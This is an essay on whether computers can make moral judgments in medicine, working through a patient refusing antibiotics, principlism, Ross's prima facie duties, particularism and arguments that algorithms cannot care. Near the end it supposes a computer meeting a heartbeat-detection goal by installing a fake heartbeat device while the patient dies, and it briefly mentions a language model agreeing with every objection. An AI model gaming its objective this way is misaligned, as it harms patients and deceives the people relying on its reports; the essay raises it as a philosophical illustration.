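# Can Computers Make Moral Judgments in Medicine?

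## What a moral judgment in medicine involves

A moral judgment is a verdict, held for reasons, that an action is right or better than another. Doctors and nurses make such judgments when they know what a treatment would do but must still decide whether they ought to give it. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have built programs that give verdicts on such cases. Other writers hold that a program cannot judge these cases, however good its verdicts look.

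*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a case that contains most of the difficulty of moral judgment in medicine. A man has an infection that will probably kill him without treatment, and an antibiotic would almost certainly cure it. He is a competent adult, meaning roughly that he can understand his situation and make a decision about it. He refuses the drug because his religion, which he has followed for many years, forbids medicine. The staff can accept his refusal as final or try again to change his mind. Anderson and colleagues consider only these two actions and judge that the staff should accept his refusal, although he will probably die.

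A third action is to treat him against his will. Anderson and colleagues leave it out because the dilemma they study never extends to force. *Physician autonomy and patient rights* (Bolcato, Shander and colleagues, 2021) analyses a 2018 Italian ruling, upheld on appeal in 2020, that convicted a doctor of violent assault for ordering a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused blood on religious grounds. The court did not accept urgent necessity as a defence. Treating a patient without consent is also a criminal offence in Poland, according to *Between Autonomy and Paternalism*. Forced treatment still belongs on the list of actions, because any person or program that ranks the three needs a reason for putting it last. A legal right to refuse treatment does not always remove the difficulty. American patients may lawfully refuse blood, but several authors cited in *Ethics in the operating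 room*, a systematic review, point out that patients do not always state their wishes clearly. The surgeon then has to judge how well anyone knows what the patient wanted.

### The medical question and the moral question

The staff face a medical question about what each action will do. To answer it, they need to know how likely the infection is to kill the man, how well the drug works, and perhaps how often patients like him change their minds. They also face a moral question about which action should come first. Two doctors can agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to knock on the man's door again.

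The moral question also depends on facts other than medical forecasts. Anderson and colleagues hold that a refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands his condition and the consequences of going without treatment, and is sufficiently free of both outside constraints, such as family pressure or lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears or values that will probably change. Suppose the man had refused because a neighbour told him the tablets were poisoned. The infection, the drug and the odds would be the same, but the case for another conversation would be much stronger.

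Checking these conditions is partly a matter of finding facts, but somebody also has to decide which fears are irrational and how much understanding is sufficient. The man's long-standing beliefs matter to that decision because he is unlikely to drop them next month. The medical and moral questions are distinct, but much of the work at the bedside is neither purely medical nor purely moral. A program that took "fully autonomous" as an input would be relying on a judgment that a person had already made.

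### Four principles, and duties that can lose

The most widely used vocabulary for the moral question comes from two American bioethicists, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was first published in 1979. Their approach, called principlism, rests on four principles, which *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes as follows. Respect for autonomy has a negative side, not subjecting a person's autonomous actions to control by others, and a positive side, which includes disclosing information, checking that the patient understands it and helping him decide for himself. Beneficence means doing good and also preventing or removing harm. Non-maleficence means not inflicting harm. Justice concerns fairness across the wider population of patients. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain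 Stimulation Treatments* sets justice aside because what a clinician owes an individual patient can be discussed separately from how a health system allocates resources, and it can stay in the background here for the same reason.

When the man refuses the antibiotic, beneficence favours giving it to him and respect for autonomy favours leaving him alone. If preventing harm belongs to beneficence, letting him die is a failure to do good. Anderson and colleagues put preventable harm under non-maleficence, so on their scheme his death counts against that duty as well. The classification matters if one of the two duties is stronger. Renewed attempts at persuasion are also hard to classify. Anderson and colleagues treat any such attempt as going against the man's autonomy, but the positive side of the principle seems to require at least one careful conversation to make sure he has understood,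 though by the fifth it is hard to call it anything but pressure.

The staff cannot fulfil all of these duties together, but each can still be a real duty. The standard explanation comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) calls an act a prima facie duty if it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and would therefore be a duty proper if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant something that remains true of the situation even when another duty outweighs it. A person who rightly breaks a promise in order to help someone in distress still had a real reason to keep it.

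Ross listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence, without claiming that the list was complete. He later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties. Beauchamp and Childress's principles work like Ross's duties. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation, according to *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*.

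That leaves open which obligation is stronger. Ross thought the duty not to harm was more stringent than the duty to do good, but he denied that any principle leads from the prima facie duties to an overall verdict. He thought one has to study the situation until one forms a considered opinion, which is never more than an opinion. He compared this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. One cannot work out how beautiful the whole poem is by reasoning from its parts.

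Beauchamp and Childress call the corresponding step balancing. In their example, quoted in *Compassionate Principlism*, a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go another time, and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's need outweighs her promise to her son.

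They also limit what balancing may be used to justify. *Challenging Operations* lists six conditions they set for infringing one norm to follow another: good reasons for acting on the overriding norm, a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, no morally preferable alternative, the least infringement needed to achieve the aim, an effort to minimise the bad effects, and impartial treatment of everyone affected. Forced treatment is hard to justify under these conditions while persuasion remains possible, because persuasion infringes the man's autonomy less. But the conditions do not specify how good the reasons have to be, which was the hard part of the original question.

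### Strict priority and weights

A program needs something more definite than a considered opinion. There are two simple ways to make a ranking of considerations definite, and they can give different answers even when the ranking is the same.

Under strict priority, a lower consideration only breaks ties on a higher one, however much of the lower one is at stake. With weights, each consideration gets a number for how much it counts, and the action with the highest weighted total ranks first. The table below gives the three actions invented scores from 0 to 10 on respect for the man's autonomy and on his medical good. The last column counts autonomy double.

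| Action | Respect for autonomy | Medical good | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Try again | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Treat by force | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If autonomy has strict priority, the staff should accept, because 10 is higher than 8 and the second column doesn't matter. With the weights, they should try again. Both methods put autonomy above medical good, but they differ over whether a large gain in medical good can justify a small loss of autonomy.

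The highest-scoring action depends on how much weight autonomy gets relative to medical good. If autonomy has weight *w* and medical good has weight 1, accepting scores 10*w*, trying again scores 8*w* + 6, and force scores 10. Accepting scores highest if *w* is above 3, trying again if it is between 0.5 and 3, and force if it is below 0.5. People who agree about everything in the table except the last column could therefore defend any of the three actions. Strict priority never selects trying again with these scores. It selects accepting if autonomy ranks first and force if medical good ranks first.

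A large enough weight on autonomy gives it strict priority over medical good. If both are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, any *w* above 10 makes one point of autonomy count for more than the highest possible medical score. If medical good has no upper limit, no finite weight gives autonomy strict priority.

Both methods have serious defenders in ethics. The American political philosopher John Rawls ranked a principle of basic rights strictly above a principle for distributing benefits and burdens. The Spanish bioethicist Diego Gracia divides the four principles into two levels, giving non-maleficence and justice absolute precedence over beneficence and autonomy. *Limits of life and ethical imperatives* applies this ranking to infants born at the edge of viability, where the duty not to inflict useless pain overrides a family's wish to do everything possible. Gracia's ranking is harder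 to apply to the antibiotic case, because someone would first have to decide whether the relevant harm is the death the staff would allow or the assault they would commit to prevent it.

Ross weighs moral considerations against each other rather than ranking them. He imagined a case where keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. He did not think the extra unit justified breaking the promise, but a much greater difference might, so the promise has considerable but finite weight. Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their principles either. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* notes that the four were meant to carry equal weight and that autonomy has come to dominate in Western practice. Gillon (2003), in *Ethics needs principles*, argues that autonomy should be "first among equals", which could mean that it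 carries great weight but hardly that it has strict priority.

Giving one principle strict priority over another can require giving up a great deal for very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Rawls, asking whether a massive benefit to the worst off might justify a trivial violation of somebody's rights. If principles are weighed instead, nobody has said where the weights come from. Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is "half a conception". Anderson and colleagues add that, without a decision procedure, people can excuse whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty the strongest.

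They do not think fixed weights would solve the problem, because the refusal case suggests that one number per duty cannot express how the duties bear on each other. They accept the refusal because staff must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision about his own body, and on that reasoning the size of the harm hardly matters. If the decision is less than fully autonomous, the size of the harm matters again. Autonomy therefore has strict priority in some cases, while others call for something like weighing, and a program that reproduced this pattern would need a rule with more structure than strict priority or weighing has alone.

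### Three questions about computers

People who argue about computers and medical ethics often treat three questions as one. Can a computer give the verdict a good clinician would give? If it can, is it making a moral judgment? And should anyone rely on it?

Whether something gives the right answer, whether it makes a judgment, and whether anyone should rely on it are separate questions. A card on the bed rail printed with "accept his refusal" would have the right answer for this patient, but nobody would say the card had judged anything. A surgeon who despises religion does judge, in the fullest sense, but the hospital should still keep him away from this decision. The philosopher James Moor separates competence from reliance in much the same way. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he observes that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal,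 and she could still have good reason to prefer deciding for herself. He also thinks it might be wise to let a machine distribute aid after a disaster if the people in charge were too biased or too disorganised to do it fairly.

Even the question about verdicts is complicated, because good clinicians disagree. Moor suggests testing a machine's competence either by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify its decisions and assessing the justifications. He prefers the second test because of this disagreement among clinicians. A persuasive justification is evidence of competence, but the two sides dispute whether it is also evidence of judging.

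Moor's classification of agents provides some vocabulary for that dispute. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that has to dispense the right amount of money. An explicit ethical agent can process moral information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can also do this, but has consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about things) and free will, as normal adult humans do. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allows that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent may merely act as if it had principles.

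The main positions differ on what a program would need, beyond reaching the right verdicts, to make a moral judgment. Some philosophers argue that a program has no moral priorities of its own, only those people have given it. Others hold that moral judgment depends on caring what happens to the patient, and that an algorithm cannot care. Researchers who build these programs reply that a program can learn priorities closely enough from ethicists' verdicts or from the choices of clinicians and the public. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now rank medical priorities when users ask. Still others accept computers as advisers but would leave people to set the priorities.

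## The argument that programs have no moral priorities of their own

The staff treating the man who refuses his antibiotic must decide which of three actions comes first. One argument against giving a computer their job is that a program can only repeat an order of priority that somebody gave it. No single writer sets out the full argument, so the version below is reconstructed from several writers, most of whom would object to some part of it.

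1. To judge morally is to rank the possible actions by moral priority.
2. The ranking follows neither from the facts of the case nor from a list of moral principles.
3. A program has only the ranking that someone put into it.
4. Therefore a program calculates and does not judge.

This argument does not by itself show that programs cannot make moral judgments. If judging is ranking, then a program that ranks actions by a hospital committee's priorities is judging. The argument needs the further assumption that anyone who judges must rank by their own priorities, and "own" could mean several things.

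### Judgment and calculation

The contrast between judging and calculating comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. ELIZA was a small program that held typed conversations, most famously as a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum became a critic of his own field, and in 1976 he published a book subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, a computation that a programmer can eventually program, from choosing, which comes from judgment and takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

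Weizenbaum was mostly concerned with what computers ought to do. In passages quoted by Berry (2023) in *The Limits of Computation*, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that they can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being. He accepts that their decisions might be correct in some cases, but objects that they would always reach them on bases that no human being should be willing to accept. By that standard, a correct verdict about the antibiotic is not enough if the program reached it on an unacceptable basis.

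He also quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that certain policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". Her policymakers were people, and people can calculate in her sense when they rely on figures to settle a question that figures cannot settle. Anyone who uses this contrast to argue against computers therefore has to explain what people do differently when they judge.

### Why a list of principles gives no ranking

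The medical facts alone do not determine how to rank the three actions. It is harder to show that the facts and moral principles together still do not determine the ranking.

The American philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that Beauchamp and Childress's four principles do not settle which principle should prevail when two conflict. According to *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (Heuser, Steil and Salloch, 2025), they regarded the principles as names for matters worth considering, with no systematic relationship between them. Clouser and Gert wanted an overarching moral theory to supply that relationship. Critics from the casuist tradition, who reason from exemplary cases, thought that abstract principles could not help resolve a conflict and that the answer had to come from the circumstances. Heuser and colleagues observe that both camps think some further faculty or procedure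 is necessary.

Whether a procedure can rank moral priorities matters a great deal for computers, because a program can run a procedure. If Clouser and Gert had a complete theory, the ranking would follow from the theory and the facts, and a program given both could work out the order in a case nobody had considered before. Utilitarians believe they already have such a theory, since they rank actions by the total well-being each would produce. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that people can rarely foresee all the consequences of a moral decision. That makes the total hard to calculate for people and programs alike, but it doesn't show that the ranking comes from anything other than the theory and the facts.

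So the argument depends on the claim that no theory of this kind could be complete. Ross comes close to this claim by leaving conflicts between duties to considered opinion. Generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) classes Ross as a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about overall duty.

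The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy also rejects general principles about prima facie duties, such as the principle that having promised to do something always counts in favor of doing it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a feature which is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. He calls this the holism of reasons and thinks it holds outside ethics too. For example, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

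Medicine has many cases like this. A drug's sedative effect is a reason to give it to a patient the night before an operation, but a reason to withhold it from a dying woman whose children are on their way to say goodbye. If Dancy is right, a fixed weight is unsuited to representing a moral consideration, because a weight of 2 counts in the same direction and by the same amount wherever it appears.

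Generalists reply that one can write the variation into the principle. For example, sleepiness counts in a drug's favour unless the patient has a reason to stay awake. On one reading, Kant held a principle of this kind, that happiness counts in favour of an action whenever pursuing it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that principles which survived in this way would be "cosmic accidents". The philosopher Selim Berker argues that if no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict, it is no longer clear what particularists mean by saying that a reason counts in favour of something.

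John McDowell doubts that anyone could finish writing down the exceptions. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that however subtle and thoughtful a person is, any moral code they write will in some cases strike them as wrong when applied mechanically. This can happen without a change of mind, because the code never captured what they thought.

McDowell denies that this makes moral judgment inconsistent, although people tend to assume that nobody can go on in the same way without a rule. He uses an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, believing he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing he wrote up to 1000 ruled this out. No number of correct answers can prove that some inner mechanism will keep the next one correct. When we confidently expect 1002, McDowell thinks, we are relying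 on a shared human sense of what is similar to what. If arithmetic depends on that sense, then depending on it is hardly an objection to ethics.

The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think this kind of skill requires the patterns that particularists deny. They argue that a person could become reliable at judging new cases only if a finite number of considerations can matter and a finite number of conditions strengthen or cancel them in regular ways. Similarly, a fluent speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if she cannot state the rule it breaks.

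The case for computers does not depend on the generalists being right. Philosophers on both sides usually accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Some correspondence between full descriptions of cases and correct verdicts therefore exists, even if it is too long and shapeless to be called a principle. Somebody has to write that correspondence down for a program with hand-written rules. A program that learns from examples only has to approximate it in the cases that actually arise, and nobody has to be able to state what the program has learned. Uncodifiability is thus a serious objection to hand-written rules but a much weaker one to trained systems.

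### What an experienced doctor notices

McDowell thinks that nobody can rank concerns in advance for every situation life may bring. Instead, he thinks a person perceives which concern matters in the situation at hand. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble may well care about both the party and the friend. She goes to her friend because the trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters, and someone who shared her outlook would see it too.

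In *Against the iDoctor* (2018), the physician Kyle Karches describes something similar in general practice, relying on Dreyfus's comparison of beginners and experts at chess. A beginner follows rules about features anyone can pick out. A master with long experience sees at once which move to make, and Dreyfus saw no reason to assume that the beginner's rules still play any part. Experience also makes the master faster, whereas a program that searches a database for relevant rules slows down as the database grows.

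Karches finds the same contrast in taking a patient's history. Medical students take the longest and still miss what is clinically relevant. An experienced doctor needs a fraction of the time and would have trouble explaining how she does it. His best moral example is an elderly man whose blood-pressure tablets make him so dizzy that he can no longer drive to visit his family. The guidelines recommend treatment, but a doctor who knows how much such visits matter might accept a higher blood pressure. Karches thinks a machine with no memories of anything comparable would fail to see why driving is important to him.

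This is a good example because somebody has to notice that the driving matters before any ranking can account for it. It is less clear that one needs a family to notice. A doctor with no living relatives could learn it from her patients, and presumably many have.

Karches also mentions that programs had difficulty resolving whether "it" meant the dog or the window in the sentence "Mary saw a dog in the window; she wanted it". Language models now handle such sentences without trouble. He cites DeepDream, a Google program that covered a photograph of President Obama with eyeballs and birds, as a sign of how strangely neural networks process images. But DeepDream works by reinforcing whatever patterns it detects in an image, so some strangeness was to be expected.

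A more awkward problem is that Dreyfus and Karches describe expertise as a kind of pattern recognition that nobody can reduce to rules, and trained networks are good at pattern recognition. Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, accepts that machine-learning systems sometimes outperform practitioners in narrowly defined diagnostic tasks, but denies that predictive performance amounts to moral understanding.

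Karches's argument about feedback is stronger. A chess program can learn from whether it won. A doctor in general practice may never see the patient again, and patients who do return often report an ambiguous mixture of benefits and side effects. The moral part of the decision has no such result, since nothing that happens to the dizzy man next year will show whether his visits were worth the added risk of a stroke. A program that learns to make such decisions has to get its answers from people, so its priorities still come from outside. Karches concedes that technical progress could overcome his arguments.

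### Options that no scale ranks

Sometimes two options may have no ranking. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls options "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's example in *Human in the Loop!* is the choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect. A medical example might be an 84-year-old woman with failing kidneys, who could start dialysis and live longer or do without it and spend her remaining time at home. Suppose neither course is better for her. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a shorter drive to the dialysis unit, should settle the choice. It doesn't seem to, which suggests that they were never equal.

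A weighted total cannot express this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Strict priority has the same limitation. A programmer could have a program return "on a par" as a fourth possible answer, which is roughly what Chang recommends. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a person when they meet one. She also expects machines to keep making choices for us and wants them to do it well, so her work does not support a general ban on ranking by computer.

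Chang thinks people can commit to an option in a hard choice in a way that machines cannot. When options are incomparable, or when we know too little about them, she holds that how they compare does not forbid us to flip a coin. When they are on a par, that relation never makes flipping a coin permissible, and a person should commit to one of them instead. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with her, explains that commitment creates a reason where the existing reasons have run out, and that machines, however sophisticated, cannot exercise this power for us. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of choosing a partner. By committing to Harry, who was previously on a par with Tom and Dick, you make him the best person to spend your life with. Goodman (2021) concludes from the existence of parity that AI cannot and should not resolve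 some choices.

In the dialysis case, though, the woman herself has to commit, and neither her doctor nor a program can do it for her. Chang's point separates doctors from programs only where clinicians have commitments of their own to make, as when hospice staff decide what kind of care they will commit to. It also challenges the premise that to judge morally is to rank. If someone can exercise moral judgment by committing to an option that was no better than its rival, some moral judgments are not rankings.

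### What the losing duty leaves behind

A ranking records which action came first but omits the reasons for the others. Many philosophers believe that a duty outweighed by another still binds in some way, and they call what remains moral residue. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. Similarly, the staff who accept the man's refusal might owe him relief from his symptoms and a clear assurance that he can still change his mind.

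Dancy makes a related point about principles. If every moral principle stated that some type of action is always wrong, or always right, then whenever two principles conflicted in a case, at least one would have to be false. There could be no real conflict, with genuine reasons on both sides.

McDowell's picture of the virtuous person leaves less room for residue. He thinks that when a situation calls for courage, the reasons for staying silence the danger, so that it gives the brave person no reason at all to run away, rather than a reason that is outweighed. On the ward, this would mean that once the staff see the refusal as the fact that matters, the prospect of the man's death gives them no reason to treat him. That seems too strong, because a nurse who said there was no reason to save his life would worry her colleagues even if she acted exactly as they did.

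If moral residue exists, whether a program can represent it depends on how much the program stores. A ranking of the options is not enough. Whether the man is refusing the antibiotic or a competent adult is refusing cough syrup, the staff should rank accepting the refusal first, trying again second and force last. Yet the first refusal leaves a grave need unmet, while the second leaves almost none.

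The scores used to rank the actions can show more than the ranking does. If a program records that the winning action scored 0 out of 10 for medical good, it can report the shortfall, and its designers can attach further duties to a shortfall of that size. The program could then keep track of what the staff still owe the man. This would not make it feel compunction, but that might not matter to a hospital that wanted his pain relieved.

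### Borrowed priorities

The claim that programs have no moral rankings is false if taken literally. Mussie notes that decision-support tools already help clinicians with triage and resource allocation. Transplant services also use computed scores to rank patients waiting for an organ. If the score puts the sickest patient first, the program applies a moral priority to everyone on the list, placing urgency above the number of years a transplant is likely to add.

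Defenders of the argument can still claim that the program's ranking is borrowed, because a committee decided that urgency should come first and the program only sorts. But doctors also get their priorities from others, including parents, teachers, religions and professional codes. Mussie points out that they relied on guidelines, scoring systems and protocols long before AI. McDowell describes moral teaching as showing a pupil what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why. If getting priorities from other people ruled out making moral judgments, nobody could make them.

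The usual reply is that a doctor can question what she was taught and then keep, change or drop it, so the priorities that survive her questioning are her own, wherever she got them. Mussie wants clinicians to have the same capacity when they use algorithms. They should be able to interpret, question and, if necessary, override the output, and this takes more than the technical authority to reject a recommendation.

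The reply works, but only by giving up the claim that it matters whether a priority is borrowed. Owning a priority now depends on what someone can do with it. It also follows that doctors do not always exercise judgment. Karches describes record systems that prompt doctors to order screening tests, such as a colonoscopy for every patient who turns fifty, and he doubts that busy doctors will resist once insurers tie payment to completing the tests. Mussie warns that clinicians may defer to an algorithm even when they have reasons to doubt it. A doctor who does this is calculating in Arendt's sense. She can still stop and ask whether this patient wants the test, and defenders of the argument now have to show that a program cannot.

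### Hand-written rules

Programs that follow hand-written rules do lack moral priorities of their own. If a triage program favours younger patients, a nurse might object that this is unfair to a woman of 60 who has had poor care all her life. The program will recalculate and return the same order. It cannot consider the objection, so that is left to the people who wrote the rule. They could add a rule for changing the rules, perhaps one that lowers the weight on age after fifty complaints. But they would have chosen the number fifty, and the program would count the complaints without considering whether any were justified.

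Such a program also cannot detect when its ranking does not apply. If its programmers gave it fields only for age, diagnosis and consent, it cannot record that a neighbour told the patient his tablets were poisoned, so it will treat his refusal like any other. The programmers can add a field for misinformation after learning of the case, but McDowell would expect another case that the new field does not cover.

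When written rules are short and public, people have a basis for challenging a program's output. They can read the rule about age, find out who wrote it and argue with them. Weizenbaum overlooked this advantage in 1972 when he complained, in words that Berry quotes, that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody has a basis on which to challenge it.

### Learned systems

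The premise that somebody put the ranking in is less clearly true of a system that learns from examples. People chose the examples and supplied the answers, but nobody chose the individual numbers the system uses to judge a new case, and perhaps nobody can explain what those numbers mean together. Weizenbaum's complaint applies better to such a system than to a list of rules.

In one respect these systems resemble McDowell's pupils, who go on to new cases from a few examples without anyone telling them a universal principle. McDowell would resist the comparison because he thinks pupils manage this against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life, which a program does not have. A program might turn out to be like the pupil who writes 1004. Karches gives real examples of such surprises from driverless cars, which mistook a garbage bag for a running pedestrian and a cloud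 for a truck.

But McDowell also allows that there could be a good scientific argument, based on a person's physiology, for expecting that person's behaviour not to go astray. Tests of a program and studies of its inner workings could provide similar assurance, but they would not show that the program understood what it was doing. McDowell imagines someone who continues the series correctly while feeling that sheer habit has taken control from his reason. That person would write the same numbers as someone who felt his reason was in control.

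Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a learned system can tell when its usual ranking doesn't apply. A user can tell a language model about the poisoned tablets or the drive to see the family, so it won't necessarily overlook them for lack of an input field. It may still weigh them wrongly, particularly in settings unlike those its training data came from. Mussie describes research in Ethiopia in which older patients and health professionals reported that the family's involvement could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the practitioner's recommendations. A system trained where autonomy dominates might put the patient's preferences first without recognizing that local people would dispute this. Whether they would be right is a further moral question, but a good judge would at least notice that it had come up.

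The claim that programs cannot revise their priorities for reasons is harder to assess. Training does change a system's priorities, but a training label marks an answer as right or wrong without giving a reason. If the trainers reversed every label, the same procedure would produce the opposite priorities just as well. Parents who praise cruelty may also raise a cruel child, but the child can later reject that upbringing after hearing a good argument or meeting a victim. A system that only returns a verdict cannot do this, because nobody can put an argument to it, so its developers have to hear the argument and retrain it.

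A language model may change its answer when a user argues with it. That alone proves little, since a program that agreed with every objection would do the same. To revise a priority for a reason, the model would have to accept good objections and reject bad ones, including on questions its trainers had not answered. The new priority would also have to last beyond one conversation to count as the model's own.

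## The argument that algorithms cannot care

A nurse who tells colleagues that a triage rule is unfair to a 60-year-old woman speaks up because she cares what happens to the woman. Many critics of computer judgment think that a program has no moral priorities of its own because it does not care about anything. But "care" can mean several things, and a program might care in one sense without caring in the others.

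### Computers that don't give a damn

In a 1979 essay about understanding language, the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025) explains in *Haugeland's understanding* that Haugeland began from the idea that a piece of text makes sense only as part of a larger whole, and that he distinguished four kinds of whole.

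In the simplest case, a system of rules such as chess, an observer can interpret a computer's output as a queen move only if it fits the position on the board, which depends on how the observer interpreted all the earlier outputs. Conversation also draws on common sense, any part of which may be relevant. Readers of Karches's example use it to work out that Mary wanted the dog and not the window.

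Readers must also follow a situation as it changes. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, includes a folk tale in which Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, he pulls until it breaks loose, and he lands on his back, proud to see the moon in the sky again. To get the joke, a reader must track what Khoja believes as well as where the moon is.

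Haugeland's remark about computers concerns his last kind of whole, the reader's own life. People have a sense of who they are, which their experiences can enlarge or diminish, and he thought computers have no such sense. On this view, a computer could follow every sentence of a story about a humiliated man and still not understand why he left the room.

Lemelin accepts that language models meet challenges that defeated older programs, but he thinks Haugeland's argument applies even more strongly to them. He rejects what he calls additive theories, which hold that a system gets closer to understanding as it gains parameters, training data or modules. He thinks some critics of AI make the same mistake when they suppose that a machine lacks one special feature that could be added to the rest. In his view, caring is what makes understanding possible.

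Haugeland took much of this from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. According to Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023), both thought that people try to get things right because their lives are finite and their mistakes can keep them from becoming what they hope to be. A computer can calculate how much fuel an aircraft has left, but it does not worry about where its own electricity will come from.

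In a later book, Haugeland predicted that no system could understand talk about people without some "ego involvement" of its own. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that one might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and that a system could simulate it without having it. A psychiatrist can understand mania without having been manic. Similarly, a program might correctly predict that a proud man will refuse a colostomy bag, even though the program cannot be embarrassed. That prediction answers a medical question, but the reply to Haugeland does not address the moral question of whether the man's embarrassment should count for more than the extra months of life.

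### Reckoning and judgment

The Canadian philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related view in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a lecture on the same theme, Smith uses "reckoning" for the calculation that computers excel at and "judgment" for deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He also describes judgment as dispassionate, so a person need not be upset to judge well.

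A system that reckons handles representations without understanding what they are about. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review of the book, quotes Smith's example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in a slot. If someone swaps the stick just before the copying starts, the file goes to the wrong one. Smith is troubled that the computer cannot distinguish the stick its user meant from whatever is in the slot.

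Hospitals have a version of this problem. Suppose a program withholds antibiotics from the patient in bed 4 because he refused them, and overnight the ward moves him to bed 6. The next man in bed 4 will go without a drug he never refused. Programmers could make staff scan wristbands, but a patient might be wearing the wrong one. Nurses confuse patients too, but a nurse who discovers the mistake understands that a particular man has missed his treatment, whatever name is on the wristband, and she goes to find him. In Smith's terms, she defers to the world when her representation of it turns out to be wrong.

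It is unclear how much of this depends on caring. Keeping track of a man as he changes beds is a technical ability, and a program with cameras might acquire much of it. Smith adds that the system must care about the difference between a thing and its description, but he says less about how any system could come to care. Drossbucket could not tell whether Smith was describing a specific mechanism or leaving room for a future theory. Smith also admits that people often fall short of judgment as he defines it.

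The computer scientist Terry Winograd reached a similar view after working in AI. He wrote SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated coloured blocks, but in the 1980s he turned to designing tools for people instead of trying to reproduce human intelligence. In a 1987 talk, quoted in an essay by the writer Evgeny Morozov (Boston Review, 2024), he said that AI techniques are to the mind what bureaucracy is to social life. Winograd replied to the essay in December 2024 in *Machines of Caring Grace*. According to the design newsletter Sendfull, the reply repeats Haugeland's remark.

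Winograd's slides for a later talk, *What's up with AI* (2025), list ten familiar candidates for the difference between people and computers, including consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and then add care. He quotes an account in which caring is something people do and are, while values are things they have and can list. On this account, people already care before they reflect on their values. Winograd also distrusts attempts to state what matters once and for all and then optimise for it. The blood-pressure target that kept a dizzy old man from driving to see his family is a small example of how this can go wrong.

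### From caring to ranking

None of this yet shows that a program without care cannot rank actions. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) links caring to ranking actions by suggesting that caring is what leads people to ask what is worth doing. The mathematician David Spivak goes further in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). His view is that mattering depends on caring, and that nothing matters to someone who cares about nothing.

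This suggests an argument about priorities. Putting one action first means treating something as mattering more than something else. If things matter only to those who care, a program that cares about nothing can copy people's priorities but has none of its own.

The argument confuses mattering to the patient with mattering to whoever makes the judgment. The man's infection would matter to him even if every member of staff were indifferent. A set of scales can rank parcels by weight without caring which is heavier. If the right order of the three actions depends on facts about the man and what he is owed, a program might likewise find that order without caring about him.

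Spivak's best answer is that a person who cares about a patient doesn't need a perfect definition of success. Suppose someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could meet this definition by installing a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Its programmers could forbid such devices, but the new definition might have a loophole too. If a person who cared about the patient learned what the computer had done, she would rush to find out how the patient was.

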